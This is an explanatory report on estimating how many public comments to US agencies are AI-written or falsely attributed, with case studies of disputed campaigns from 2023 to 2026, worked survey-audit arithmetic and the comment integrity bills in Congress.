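The method estimated that 1.5 percent of the text in consumer complaints was AI-written before ChatGPT, when the true figure was presumably close to zero. The estimate reached 15.3 percent by August 2023 and then grew slowly. Growth may have slowed because people stopped taking up the tools, or because later models wrote more like people and used fewer telltale words. The 2025 study treats its figures as a lower bound, because it could not reliably detect AI text that people had heavily revised. The figures are also shares of sentences, not of complaints.

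An error of up to 3.3 percentage points is small compared with 18 percent but larger than the AI share of a docket like either of the FCC's two. Those dockets would also contain very little text for the method to analyze.

### Choosing the reference texts

The result can be wrong if the people who wrote the human reference texts don't resemble the people who wrote the target texts. Suppose the docket in the "meticulous" example came mostly from engineers, who use the word in 0.3 percent of their own sentences. The true AI share would then be (0.5 − 0.3) / (2.1 − 0.3), or 11 percent instead of 20.

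*AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this problem in academic papers. It estimates the AI share for each group of papers from the same country and field twice, once with reference text pooled from all groups and once with the group's own. It then repeats this for papers from 2021 as a placebo, since any AI use found there is almost certainly an error.

Suitable human references would be comments sent to the same agency on similar subjects before November 2022. The analyst should keep only one copy of each form letter, because a letter with 60,000 copies would otherwise dominate the human references. The AI references should come from several models asked to comment on the docket's proposal. Earlier comments not used as references can serve as the placebo.

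The mixture method cannot identify which comments are AI-written, so investigators cannot use it to decide whom to contact. A detector can identify individual AI-written comments, but its estimate of their total number has larger errors.

### AI use in other government submissions

Studies of other political and official writing suggest that AI use has kept growing. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found at least one AI-generated paragraph in more than 15 percent of British parliamentary motions and more than 9 percent of Swedish ones by 2026. Such counts have to allow for length, because longer texts are more likely to be counted by mistake. If a detector has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each paragraph, a ten-paragraph text with no AI in it has almost a 10 percent chance of being counted.

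The web as a whole shows a similar trend. In a sample of pages from July 2026, Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release.

AI use in public comments has been reported more often than it has been measured. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in demand for government services that officials or other credible sources had attributed to AI. The surges include comments on environmental assessments in Germany, local development plans in Britain and energy policy in Japan. Officials made the attribution in 58 cases, but the study did not measure AI use, and its design cannot show that AI caused the surges. In almost all the cases, a person had used a language model to write the text and then submitted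 it by hand.

### From AI-written to fraudulent

Even a perfect test for AI-written text would have missed almost all of the nearly 18 million fake comments in the 2017 FCC docket, because they were mostly copied texts and filled-in templates.

In Weiss's docket, by contrast, at least 55 percent of the comments were AI-written, but he used nobody's identity. His program filled in only a comment box, so the comments apparently carried no names, and a definition of fraud based on names would count them as anonymous, not fraudulent. That seems too lenient for a comment in which an invented social worker describes 35 years of experience in Idaho. An analyst should report such comments separately, because they can mislead an agency even though no name is false.

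Many people have honest reasons to use the same tools. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, had people draft public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier at every level of education, and raters judged the resulting comments to be of higher quality, but the writers understood the policy no better. Federal Regulation Digest's *Comment Helper* offers an "AI Comment Drafter" for rules open for comment. Advocacy groups can use similar software to give each supporter a differently worded letter, which is no more fraudulent than a form letter if the supporter agrees to send it.

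Using AI text as a flag for fraud therefore requires knowing how many honest commenters use AI. Take an invented docket of 10,000 comments and a detector that makes no mistakes:

| | Comments | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,000 | 600 |
| Not fraudulent | 9,000 | 2,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,300 |

AI-written comments make up 33 percent of the docket, and fraudulent comments make up 10 percent. Only 18 percent of the AI-written comments are fraudulent, and 400 of the fraudulent comments contain no AI text. The correction formula gives the right prevalence if the analyst knows that 30 percent of honest commenters used AI. Assuming 25 percent raises the estimate to 23 percent, and assuming 33 percent lowers it to zero. Better detectors would not help, because the uncertainty is about how many honest commenters used AI.

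Honest commenters' use of AI is also changing. If they come to use it as often as fraudsters do, AI-written text will not be evidence of fraud. About 18 percent of the sentences in the consumer complaints sent to one federal agency appear to have been AI-assisted already in 2024. A similar share in a docket today would therefore not be unusual, and Lambert's 30 percent is not good evidence of fraud.

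Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that might be AI-generated. In the invented docket, a screen that detected AI text perfectly would remove 2,700 honest comments along with 600 fakes. It would also most affect people who find writing difficult, who may benefit most from AI tools.

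A detector can still help an analyst choose whom to ask. Suppose it flags 20 percent of a docket but 95 percent of one batch that arrived through a single account. Most of that batch probably came from the same software. An advocacy group might have written a letter for each willing member, or a marketing firm might have attached machine-written letters to names from a list. The text looks the same in both cases, so the analyst has to ask the people named or check the sender's records.

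## Disputed comment campaigns, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, agency staff, reporters, volunteers and elected officials asked people named in four disputed campaigns whether they had sent the messages submitted in their names. In a fifth case, a solar developer looked up commenters' names and towns. All five cases concerned energy or air pollution, and the messages went to state or local bodies. Every check found messages that were probably fraudulent, but only one came close to measuring how common they were. News reports and advocacy groups often blamed AI, but none of the checks showed that AI had written the messages.

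### Letters about fracking in Ohio's state parks

In the summer of 2023, Ohio's Oil and Gas Land Management Commission posted about 1,100 letters in favour of fracking in state parks and on other public land. Save Ohio Parks, a volunteer group that opposes fracking, noticed that the letters differed only in the names and contact details at the bottom. They had arrived in five batches, and the letters in each batch were time-stamped to the same minute.

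A dozen volunteers phoned more than 800 of the people named on the letters and reached 107. Becker, Grim and colleagues (2024), in *Ohio Oil and Gas Land Management Commission must remove deceptive letters*, report that 101 of the 107 said they had not submitted a letter, two said they had, and four could not remember. Some were children, some did not speak English, and many did not know what fracking was. Cleveland.com reporter Jake Zuckerman broke the story in September 2023. Within days, almost 150 people had disowned their letters, including more than 100 whom the volunteers had helped to find.

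Of the people who answered, 94 percent denied sending the letters (exact 95 percent interval, 88 to 98 percent). The volunteers reached only 13 percent of the people they called, so the worst-case bounds on the fake share, which assume nothing about the rest, run from about 12 percent to nearly 100 percent. Those bounds are too cautious here, because half of the letters could be genuine only if impersonated people were about 50 times as likely as genuine senders to answer the volunteers. That is hard to believe, since people pick up the phone before they know what the call is about. Even if impersonated people were ten times as likely to answer, more than 80 percent of the letters would be fake.

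The callers had a stake in the result, and some people may find it easier to disown a letter when the caller plainly dislikes it. But an investigation by Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, which he had closed by August 2024, supported the callers' result. According to Becker and colleagues, he found that the Consumer Energy Alliance had collected the 1,100 people's details for another purpose and put them on the letters without their knowledge. Becker and colleagues call the alliance, which is based in Houston, an oil and gas public relations firm. If the findings cover the whole batch, the two people who confirmed their letters were probably mistaken.

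A batch of comments can be almost entirely fake and still be a modest part of the record. Becker and colleagues write that thousands of Ohioans submitted comments against fracking on public land. If the record contained 3,000 genuine comments in addition to the 1,100 letters, about 27 percent of it would be fake.

### Southern California's gas-heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against two rules that would have set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps and charged fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

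Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, used CiviClick to run the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the company had approached more than half a million people from its own database. If so, at most about 4 percent of them sent an email.

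The district's staff became suspicious of the emails before asking anyone about them. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own staff had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. These signs are weak evidence of fraud, because genuine campaigns also forward letters from one address and can thank the wrong official by mistake.

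The agency's cybersecurity team then contacted 172 of the people named and asked whether they had sent a comment or authorised someone to send one for them. Five answered. Two confirmed their emails, and three said they knew nothing about them. The agency said that it had too few answers to judge the whole batch, and the arithmetic supports it:

| | Southern California | Ohio state parks |
|---|---|---|
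| Messages | more than 20,000 | about 1,100 |
| People contacted | 172 | more than 800 |
| Answers | 5 (3%) | 107 (13%) |
| Denied | 3 | 101 |
| Confirmed | 2 | 2 |
| Did not remember | 0 | 4 |
| Denials as a share of answers | 60% | 94% |
| Exact 95% interval | 15–95% | 88–98% |
| Worst-case bounds | 2–99% | about 12% to nearly 100% |

In a campaign of 20,000 emails, the worst-case bounds run from about 350 fakes to about 19,800. Less extreme assumptions about who replies still leave a wide range. If impersonated people were a fifth as likely to reply as genuine senders, roughly the ratio that GAO's survey implies for the FCC docket, the estimate from three denials and two confirmations would be that 88 percent of the emails were fake. If they were five times as likely to reply, because they were angry, the estimate would be 23 percent. Neither calculation allows for sampling error, which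 is large with five replies.

The 172 people may not represent the other senders either. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency contacted about 175 people after reviewing the emails' language patterns and metadata. If staff chose the people whose emails looked most suspicious, the share of denials would overestimate the share for the whole campaign.

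Sending the same message to more people would be an inefficient way to improve the estimate. At a 3 percent response rate, the agency would have to contact about 13,200 people, or two-thirds of the senders, to get the 385 answers needed for a 5-point margin of error. It would need only about 2,900 phone calls if it had the senders' phone numbers and reached people as often as the Ohio volunteers did. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that the agency was considering a more "aggressive" check.

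QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article, reports that a campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more of the people named. All four denied sending emails. Combined with the agency's five answers, this gives seven denials in nine, with an exact interval from 40 to 97 percent. But the article does not say how the campaigner chose whom to call, so it is safer to treat his four answers as further evidence that some comments were fake than to use them to estimate the share.

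In February 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups also put the comments online so that people could search for their own names. The tool, announced in Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026), relies on volunteers, as New York's 2017 complaint page did, so it cannot measure prevalence. Its website, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, attributes most of the comments in its database to bulk submissions by political firms, and names both CiviClick and Swing Strategies, of Sacramento. The two firms may have collected names in different ways, so a follow-up survey should sample each firm's comments separately.

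CiviClick denies sending any email without the sender's consent. Klink said in a statement that the company had helped inform residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board. That account is consistent with the two confirmations but not with the three denials.

Nobody can say how much the emails affected the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", though a consultant has a reason to advertise success. The board had other reasons to hesitate. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

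### Emails to officials in the Bay Area and North Carolina

Some campaigns email officials directly, so their messages may never appear in a public docket. Board members of the San Francisco Bay Area's regional air district received emails asking for more study of the economic effects of its regulations. The Energy and Policy Institute, a group that monitors the utility and fossil fuel industries, obtained 85 of them through a public records request. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) attributes the campaign to the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group. The coalition used an advocacy platform called Speak4.

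Reporters then contacted people named on the emails, and ten denied sending them. The San Francisco Chronicle's *'This was forged'* takes its title from one of the ten, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, who said he had never written the letter.

If all ten denials were true, at least ten of the 85 emails, or about 12 percent, were fraudulent. This minimum is a direct count, so it has no sampling error, but it applies only to these 85 emails. The upper limit depends on how many people confirmed their emails. Ten denials among 12 people reached would suggest that most of the 85 were fake, while ten among 60 would suggest about one in six. The Sierra Club and Takemura both report the ten denials without saying how many people the newspaper reached. With only 85 emails, someone could contact every person named, by several methods if necessary, instead of sampling.

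From early July 2025, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, received nearly identical emails supporting the energy company Williams's plan to expand its Transco gas pipeline. Soraghan (2025), in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, reports that Commissioner Dan Besse counted 1,000 to 1,500 of them. Most gave plausible local details, but one came from "sexdemon@mocospace.com". Besse, a Democrat, and the board's Republican chairman, Don Martin, checked the emails by replying to some of the senders. Several wrote back that they had not sent anything and did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

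In *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (Carolina Political Review, 2025), Besse said the only replies he received were a handful of denials. If a handful means five, the exact confidence interval for the share of fakes is 48 to 100 percent. But the commissioners were not conducting a survey, and people who agreed with the emails had less reason to write back.

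The commissioners' past experience makes the denials more convincing. A Williams representative suggested some people might have forgotten submitting a letter, but Martin said no one had denied sending an email in the earlier mass campaigns he had seen. Besse said constituents usually thank him when he answers them, but this time nobody did. These recollections serve as a rough comparison group, which the checks in California and Ohio lacked.

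Williams and CiviClick, which also delivered these emails, gave accounts that do not fit together:

| Who | Account of how the emails were sent |
|---|---|
| Williams's corporate representative | Residents completed the steps on a web page, could check a draft and sent the emails themselves |
| Mike Atchie, Williams's community relations employee | Williams asked outside groups to contact officials, and the groups' supporters had opted in |
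| Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive | A third party, which he would not name, used CiviClick's platform on Williams's behalf |

If the first account is right, the emails were ordinary form letters. Atchie's account is harder to classify. When Besse asked whether people had agreed to this particular message, Atchie said that they opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". Someone who once ticked a box in support of reliable energy may not have authorised an email about a pipeline she has never heard of. As with the lead generators' offers in 2017, that depends on the text beside the box. If the text was vague, that would explain why people denied sending the emails.

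Clevinger described CiviClick as "a conduit" that runs no campaigns for anyone. That is hard to reconcile with his account of the Southern California campaign, in which the company itself contacted half a million people from its database.

Martin told a Williams representative that the emails had to stop, and they stopped the same day. In late August the board voted unanimously to raise safety and environmental concerns about the pipeline. Besse had not expected even four of the seven commissioners to support a resolution opposing the pipeline, and he said the email campaign had helped turn the board against it.

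### The Crossroads Solar comments

In Ohio's Crossroads Solar case, Open Road Renewables sought a permit from the Ohio Power Siting Board to build a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County. Doug Herling, a vice president of the company, reviewed the comments filed with the board and found at least 34 from people who appeared to have given false names or falsely claimed to live in the county. The evidence came from looking people up rather than asking them about the comments. All 34 comments opposed the project.

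Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026) rechecked the names on the 34 comments using two websites, one that compiles voter records and one that lists people's addresses. It found only one of them, a person called Smith, in the town given, and an email to the address on that comment bounced. It also found seven more suspect comments, which arrived after Herling began testifying in January.

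The recheck shows that someone else could repeat Herling's searches and get the same result. It does not measure how often such searches fail for genuine residents, because it covered only comments that had already failed. To estimate that error rate, the reporter could have looked up a random sample of commenters whose identity was not in doubt, including supporters of the project. It seems likely that most of the 34 comments that failed were fake, but the exact number is uncertain without such a sample.

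The 34 may also include comments that are false but not fraudulent. For example, someone from another county might sign her own name and claim to live in Morrow County, which is a lie but not impersonation.

Herling went on to count opinion in the docket after removing the suspect comments, the anonymous ones and repeats by the same person:

| Comments counted | Share supporting the project |
|---|---|
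| All remaining comments | more than 78% |
| From Morrow County | more than 58% |
| From the three townships where the farm would stand | 44% |

Ohio Citizen Action's *Fake Comments Are Threatening a $98 Million Ohio Solar Project* repeated only the 78 percent figure, as the share of "legitimate commenters" who supported the project. That label treats the anonymous comments Herling removed as illegitimate, although they may have come from real neighbours. The figure also includes people who live nowhere near the site. In the townships, a majority of the remaining comments still opposed the farm, so the choice of area mattered at least as much as the removal of fakes.

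The board refused the permit on 19 March 2026. Kowalski, in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*, reports that the board acknowledged the concerns about the comments but found substantial local opposition even without them. The township figure of 56 percent is consistent with that finding, but it is far from the "strong, united opposition" that the board described.

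It is also doubtful that the fake comments decided the case. The board's staff had supported the project in December, when one of the three townships was still neutral. They changed their position after that township voted 2–1 to oppose the farm. Solar Builder's *Did fake public comments cancel a 94 MW Ohio solar project?* quotes another Open Road vice president, Craig Adair, who wrote that the staff had acted solely on the views of local governments. If he is right, removing every suspect comment would not have changed the staff's advice.

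### Whether AI wrote the messages

Advocates and reporters have described the California campaigns as AI campaigns, mainly because CiviClick and Speak4 advertise AI tools. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it was unclear how CiviClick had used AI, but Government Technology reprinted the article under a headline that described the comments as AI-generated. Clevinger later denied to the newspaper and to Canary Media that the company had used AI in that campaign. He confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaigner, said he was highly sceptical of the denial.

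A campaign described as "AI-powered" may not have used AI to write its messages. According to CiviClick's account in Fast Company, its software can ask a supporter questions, such as how a tax increase would affect her budget, and draft an email from the answers. The company also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign, which doesn't require AI to write anything.

In North Carolina, AI appears to have played little part in the wording. CiviClick advertises a message generator and claims that legislative staff are 86 percent less likely to flag its output as a form email, but the emails to the Forsyth County commissioners were nearly identical, as they would be if they came from a fixed template. Carolina Political Review nevertheless concluded that Williams had paid a company to use an AI service to deceive local officials. The Ohio parks letters were also identical, and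 copying a letter 1,100 times doesn't require a language model, while a person could have typed the 41 suspect Crossroads comments by hand.

The Southern California agency is the only body known to have examined a campaign's language and metadata. Planning Magazine reported that the agency had not definitively concluded that AI wrote the emails.

Planning Magazine also mentions a British service that does use AI. A citizen registers an objection to housing projects, and the software automatically sends it to every project under review. She has chosen to object but may never have heard of a particular project, so it is unclear whether she authorised each comment, as with the supporters in Atchie's account.

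### What officials have done

The Ohio parks inquiry is the only completed official investigation among these cases, and it had little practical effect. Yost sent the Consumer Energy Alliance a letter and proposed a rule that would label such conduct a "deceptive act". According to Becker and colleagues, neither step carried a penalty. The disputed letters were still on the commission's website in August 2024, almost a year after the volunteers had given Yost's office their records. SEJ's August 2026 news summary, *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy*, says Ohio regulators have done little to stop apparently fake comments.

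In California, 22 state and local officials asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both air-district campaigns. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reproduces the Sierra Club's announcement of their letter, dated 18 March. Takemura reported that month that nobody had opened a formal investigation into the Southern California emails. In the spring, the Bay Area air district's staff recommended delaying its rule on gas water heaters by a year.

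According to lobbying disclosures reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026), Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for. The Chronicle had reported on the Bay Area campaign's disputed emails before that quarter began, so the payment does not establish who funded them. It also has no bearing on how many were fake.

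The records that could answer that question are probably privately held. Williams said that CiviClick could provide contact details for the sender of each North Carolina email, and Clevinger did not respond when Soraghan asked him about it. Investigators could use a list of senders to contact all of them, but to prove consent they would also need the page each person saw, the time they agreed and the exact message they approved. New York subpoenaed records of this kind for the 2017 docket.

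## Combining the methods in one audit

The checks in California, Ohio and North Carolina could not estimate how common fraud was in a whole record, because each used one method on one part of it. An audit can combine the methods by using text clusters and filing details to divide the docket into groups, surveying a random sample from each group, and weighting the results by the groups' sizes. No agency appears to have published an audit of this kind for a single docket.

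### Dividing the docket

The analyst starts from one fixed copy of the docket, made after the comment period closes, and puts every comment into exactly one group. Groups are most useful when nearly everyone or nearly no one in them is impersonated. A large cluster usually gets its own group, as does a batch that arrived through one account. If investigators can get a sender's records for a batch, they can count the fakes in it directly and leave it out of the survey. Comments without contact details need a separate group, since a survey cannot reach their authors. The analyst should settle the groups before reading any survey answers, because redrawing them afterwards can push the estimate in either direction.

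The weights depend on how many comments each group contains, and public totals can be badly wrong. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains that people who attached a file to a comment could state how many persons it represented, up to 999,999, and that the site added this number to the docket's total. When Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

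The General Services Administration (GSA) removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026 but left the old totals in place. A docket on federal grant rules still shows 496,606 comments received and 164,654 posted. If 50,000 of its comments were fraudulent, the prevalence would be 10 percent using the received count and 30 percent using the posted count.

The correct total can also be far larger than the number of comments the public can see. For its 2025 proposal on which waters federal law protects, EPA received 121,798 submissions and posted 2,095. Marcum and Haddad attribute much of the difference to 47 records that each represent a mass campaign. Auditors of such a docket need the agency's own files.

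### A worked example

In a hypothetical docket of 100,000 comments, the auditors email 400 people from each of the two groups they can reach, and everyone who replies answers correctly.

| Group | Comments | Contacted | Answered | Denied | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large cluster | 60,000 | 400 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Distinct texts, with contact details | 30,000 | 400 | 160 | 8 | 152 |
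| No contact details | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the people who answered are typical of their groups, 70 percent of the 60,000 comments in the cluster are fake, as are 5 percent of the 30,000 in the second group. That makes 42,000 plus 1,500, or 43,500 fakes. The 10,000 comments without contact details could add anywhere from none to 10,000 more, so the prevalence is between 43.5 and 53.5 percent. Sampling error widens this range by about 5.5 points at each end. Pooling the answers without weighting them would give 78 denials out of 260, or 30 percent, which is too low because the cluster is twice the size of the second group but supplied fewer answers.

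Worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about the people who did not answer, are much wider:

| Group | Fakes if those who answered are typical | Fewest possible | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large cluster | 42,000 | 10,500 | 55,500 |
| Distinct texts, with contact details | 1,500 | 600 | 18,600 |
| No contact details | 0 to 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Whole docket | 43,500 to 53,500 | 11,100 | 84,100 |

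The prevalence could therefore be anywhere from 11 to 84 percent. Each group's part of that 73-point range is its share of the docket multiplied by the share of its sample that did not answer. The cluster contributes 60 × 0.75 = 45 points, the distinct texts contribute 30 × 0.60 = 18 points, and the comments without contact details contribute their full 10 points. Emailing more people would not narrow the range much.

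### Following up the people who did not answer

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published a remedy for nonresponse in surveys that began with cheap mailed questionnaires. In their method, double sampling, surveyors pick a random subsample of the people who did not answer and spend heavily on reaching them. Hansen and Hurwitz did this by sending interviewers. The subsample's answers then represent everyone who did not reply. Docket auditors could telephone the people in the subsample, send them letters and try several times. A letter returned as undeliverable suggests that the address, and perhaps the person, never existed.

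Suppose the auditors pick 60 of the 300 silent people in the cluster and reach 50, of whom 45 deny the comment. If d is the number of denials in the first round, s the number of silent people, q the share of denials in the follow-up and n the number first contacted, the estimated share of fakes in the group is

(d + s × q) / n = (70 + 300 × 0.9) / 400 = 85 percent

The first round had given an estimate of 70 percent. In this example, genuine commenters answered the email at a higher rate (30 of an estimated 60) than impersonated people did (70 of an estimated 340).

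The auditors also follow up 24 of the 240 silent people in the second group. They reach 20, and one denies submitting the comment, so the estimate for that group stays at 5 percent. The docket now has an estimated 51,000 + 1,500 = 52,500 fakes, plus any among the comments without contact details, which puts the prevalence between 52.5 and 62.5 percent. The first estimate, 43.5 to 53.5 percent, was nine points too low.

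The worst-case bounds narrow as well, because the auditors now have to make assumptions only about the people whom the follow-up could not reach:

| Work done | Lowest prevalence | Highest prevalence | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails only | 11.1% | 84.1% | 73.0 |
| Emails, and 24 follow-ups among distinct texts | 11.9% | 69.9% | 58.0 |
| Emails, and 60 follow-ups in the cluster | 44.9% | 80.4% | 35.5 |
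| Emails, and all 84 follow-ups | 45.6% | 66.1% | 20.5 |

Sampling error widens the range in the last row by about five points at each end. Even so, 84 persistent attempts narrow the range far more than thousands of extra emails could.

The size of the subsample does not affect how much the range narrows. That depends on what proportion of the subsample the auditors reach, which is five in six in both groups here. Size affects the sampling error. With p as the group's estimated share of fakes, w as the share of the sample that was silent and k as the number of silent people whom each person reached has to represent, the margin for one group is

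margin = 1.96 × √{[p × (1 − p) + w × (k − 1) × q × (1 − q)] / n}

For the cluster, k is 300/50, or 6, and the margin is 6.7 points. For the whole docket, the margin is 4.4 points. Reaching 50 people out of 60 is better than reaching 60 out of 300, although the second produces more answers.

The next attempt should normally go to the group that contributes most to the range. After the emails, that is the cluster, which contributes 45 points compared with 18 for the other group. If follow-ups cost the same in both groups and the answers vary about equally, the auditors should divide their attempts in the same ratio, five to two, which puts 60 of the 84 follow-ups in the cluster and 24 in the other group.

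After both follow-ups, the cluster contributes 7.5 points, the distinct texts 3, and the comments without contact details still 10, so the last group now deserves attention. The auditors cannot email these people, but they can separate out the anonymous comments, which are not fraudulent. If 4,000 of the 10,000 are anonymous, the highest possible prevalence falls from 66.1 to 62.1 percent. For the other 6,000, the auditors can look up names and towns, and run the same searches on people already reached to measure how often they fail for genuine commenters.

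The costs determine how large a subsample to follow up. Suppose an email costs 10 cents to send, an answer costs $1 to process and a follow-up costs $40. If the silent people's answers are about as varied as everyone else's, and a is the share who answer the email, the best plan is to follow up one silent person in every

√[40 × a / (0.10 + 1 × a)]

When a is 25 percent, this fraction is one in 5.3, close to the 60 out of 300 in the example. If each follow-up cost $160, the fraction would be about one in 11.

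### What agencies could record at filing

An audit is cheaper and more accurate if the agency records the right details when comments arrive. Email confirmation would help most. The site would automatically send a confirmation link to any address a commenter gave, which would reach impersonated people within minutes, while they still remembered whether they had commented. The FCC's 2017 form offered confirmation only as an option for the person filing, and someone filing fraudulent comments has no reason to choose it.

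Confirming an email address proves only that someone controls the mailbox. A fraudster could leave the address blank or write a program to open disposable inboxes and click the links. Honest people also ignore confirmation messages, so an unconfirmed comment is not necessarily fake. Confirmed and unconfirmed comments would still make natural groups to sample separately.

The agency could also record whether each comment came through the web form, a spreadsheet or a software connection, and which account sent it. Suppose the 60,000 comments in the example's cluster came from two accounts, 42,000 from one and 18,000 from the other. Of the 100 people who answered the email, 68 of the 70 from the first account denied their comments, as did two of the 30 from the second. The estimate for the cluster is still 70 percent, but its margin of error falls from 9 points to 4. The auditors would also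 know which account to investigate.

A campaign identifier would do the same for organised letters. An organisation filing in bulk would register, receive a code for its comments and agree to keep proof of its supporters' consent. Auditors could see that proof without a subpoena. A dishonest firm might fabricate it, as Fluent did in 2017, so the auditors would still have to contact some of the people named.

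Server logs need more care because they contain information about honest commenters as well as fraudsters. An agency could link the logs to comment numbers, store them apart from the public docket, give only auditors access and delete them after a fixed period.

Political Wire mentioned in June 2026 that some agencies are considering systems to screen out AI-written comments. These systems could make an audit harder. If a system rejects comments and keeps no copies, auditors cannot ask the people named on them whether they wrote them, and so cannot measure how many honest comments the system blocks. Labelling suspect comments and keeping them in the docket would avoid this.

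### The comment integrity bills

Congress has considered the problem twice in three years, mainly because of the volume of comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, found that comments published on Regulations.gov's rulemaking dockets rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. A few dockets with very large responses account for most of these comments, and such dockets are becoming more common. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* that by July 2026 the Internal Revenue Service and the Treasury were receiving an overwhelming number of comments on proposed tax rules, many of them AI-generated.

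The House passed the first bill, H.R. 7528, in May 2024 without a recorded vote. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, sponsored it, and Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible, spoke for it. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (Congressional Record, 2024) would have required agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment. It would also have required them to label mass comments, which it defined as a large volume of identical or substantively identical comments from different signatories in an organised campaign. Agencies could have posted one sample of such a letter with a count of the copies. Raskin said this would spare them from posting the same paragraph thousands of times while still recording how many people had sent it.

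A Senate committee replaced the bill's whole text that November and approved the new version 9–0, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Committee Record* (2024). The new version of U.S. Congress' *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) dropped the duties on agencies and would instead have required the White House budget office to report every year for five years on the prevalence and effects of mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended.

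Higgins's second bill, H.R. 9643, reached the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 with nearly the same text as the first. The Office of Rep. Clay Higgins presented it as a response to AI and automated tools that flood agencies with comments. On 22 July, the committee's chairman, James Comer, offered a replacement text at its meeting. U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) kept the other duties but removed the option to post a single sample.

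| | House, May 2024 | Senate committee, November 2024 | H.R. 9643 as introduced | Comer's text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies check that a human filed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agencies label mass comments | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agencies may post one copy and a count | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agencies publish a policy on mass and computer-generated comments | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
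| Report on prevalence of computer-generated comments | GAO, once | Budget office yearly, GAO once | GAO, once | GAO, once |
| Report on prevalence of falsely attributed comments | No | Budget office yearly | No | No |

The committee approved an amended bill by 24 votes to 19. Legis1, a legislative news service, reported that Republicans cast all the votes in favour and Democrats all those against, a sharp change from 2024. The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) reports that Higgins had told the committee that he had amended the language to meet the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill". In August 2026 LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) still listed the committee vote as the latest action.

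Comer's change helps anyone estimating fraud. If agencies post every copy and publish names, addresses and filing times, outsiders can see those details within a campaign. Machine-readable labels would also give auditors ready-made clusters. The labels should not be treated as a sign of fraud, and the bill itself calls mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process".

The check for a human would do less than its supporters suggest. It might have stopped the California student's software in 2017, but the bill does not explain how the check would apply to bulk files. If one person uploads a spreadsheet with 400,000 stolen names, it is unclear whether that counts as a human submitting each comment. Higgins told the committee that his concern began with repeated comments from "false profiles", but his bill would not require agencies to check whether commenters give their true names.

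Only the Senate's 2024 text would have required a regular estimate of false attribution. It did not define the term, suggest a method or authorise new money, so the reports might have offered little more than agencies' impressions. A requirement to audit a few large dockets each year, with a stated method and funding, would be more useful. There may still be time to propose one, since ACUS asked the public in October 2026 how agencies should process comments, as Marcum and Paine noted.

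### Would checks deter honest commenters?

Agencies have long resisted checking names. Officials told GAO that they suspected questions about identity would have "quite a chilling effect" on people's willingness to comment. The concern is reasonable, although nobody seems to have measured the effect and the agencies had their own reason to avoid the work. An employee may want to anonymously report what her company does. In 2026 the Census Bureau took comments on a proposal to leave undocumented immigrants out of the count used to apportion House seats, and the people most affected had an obvious reason not to prove who they were to the government.

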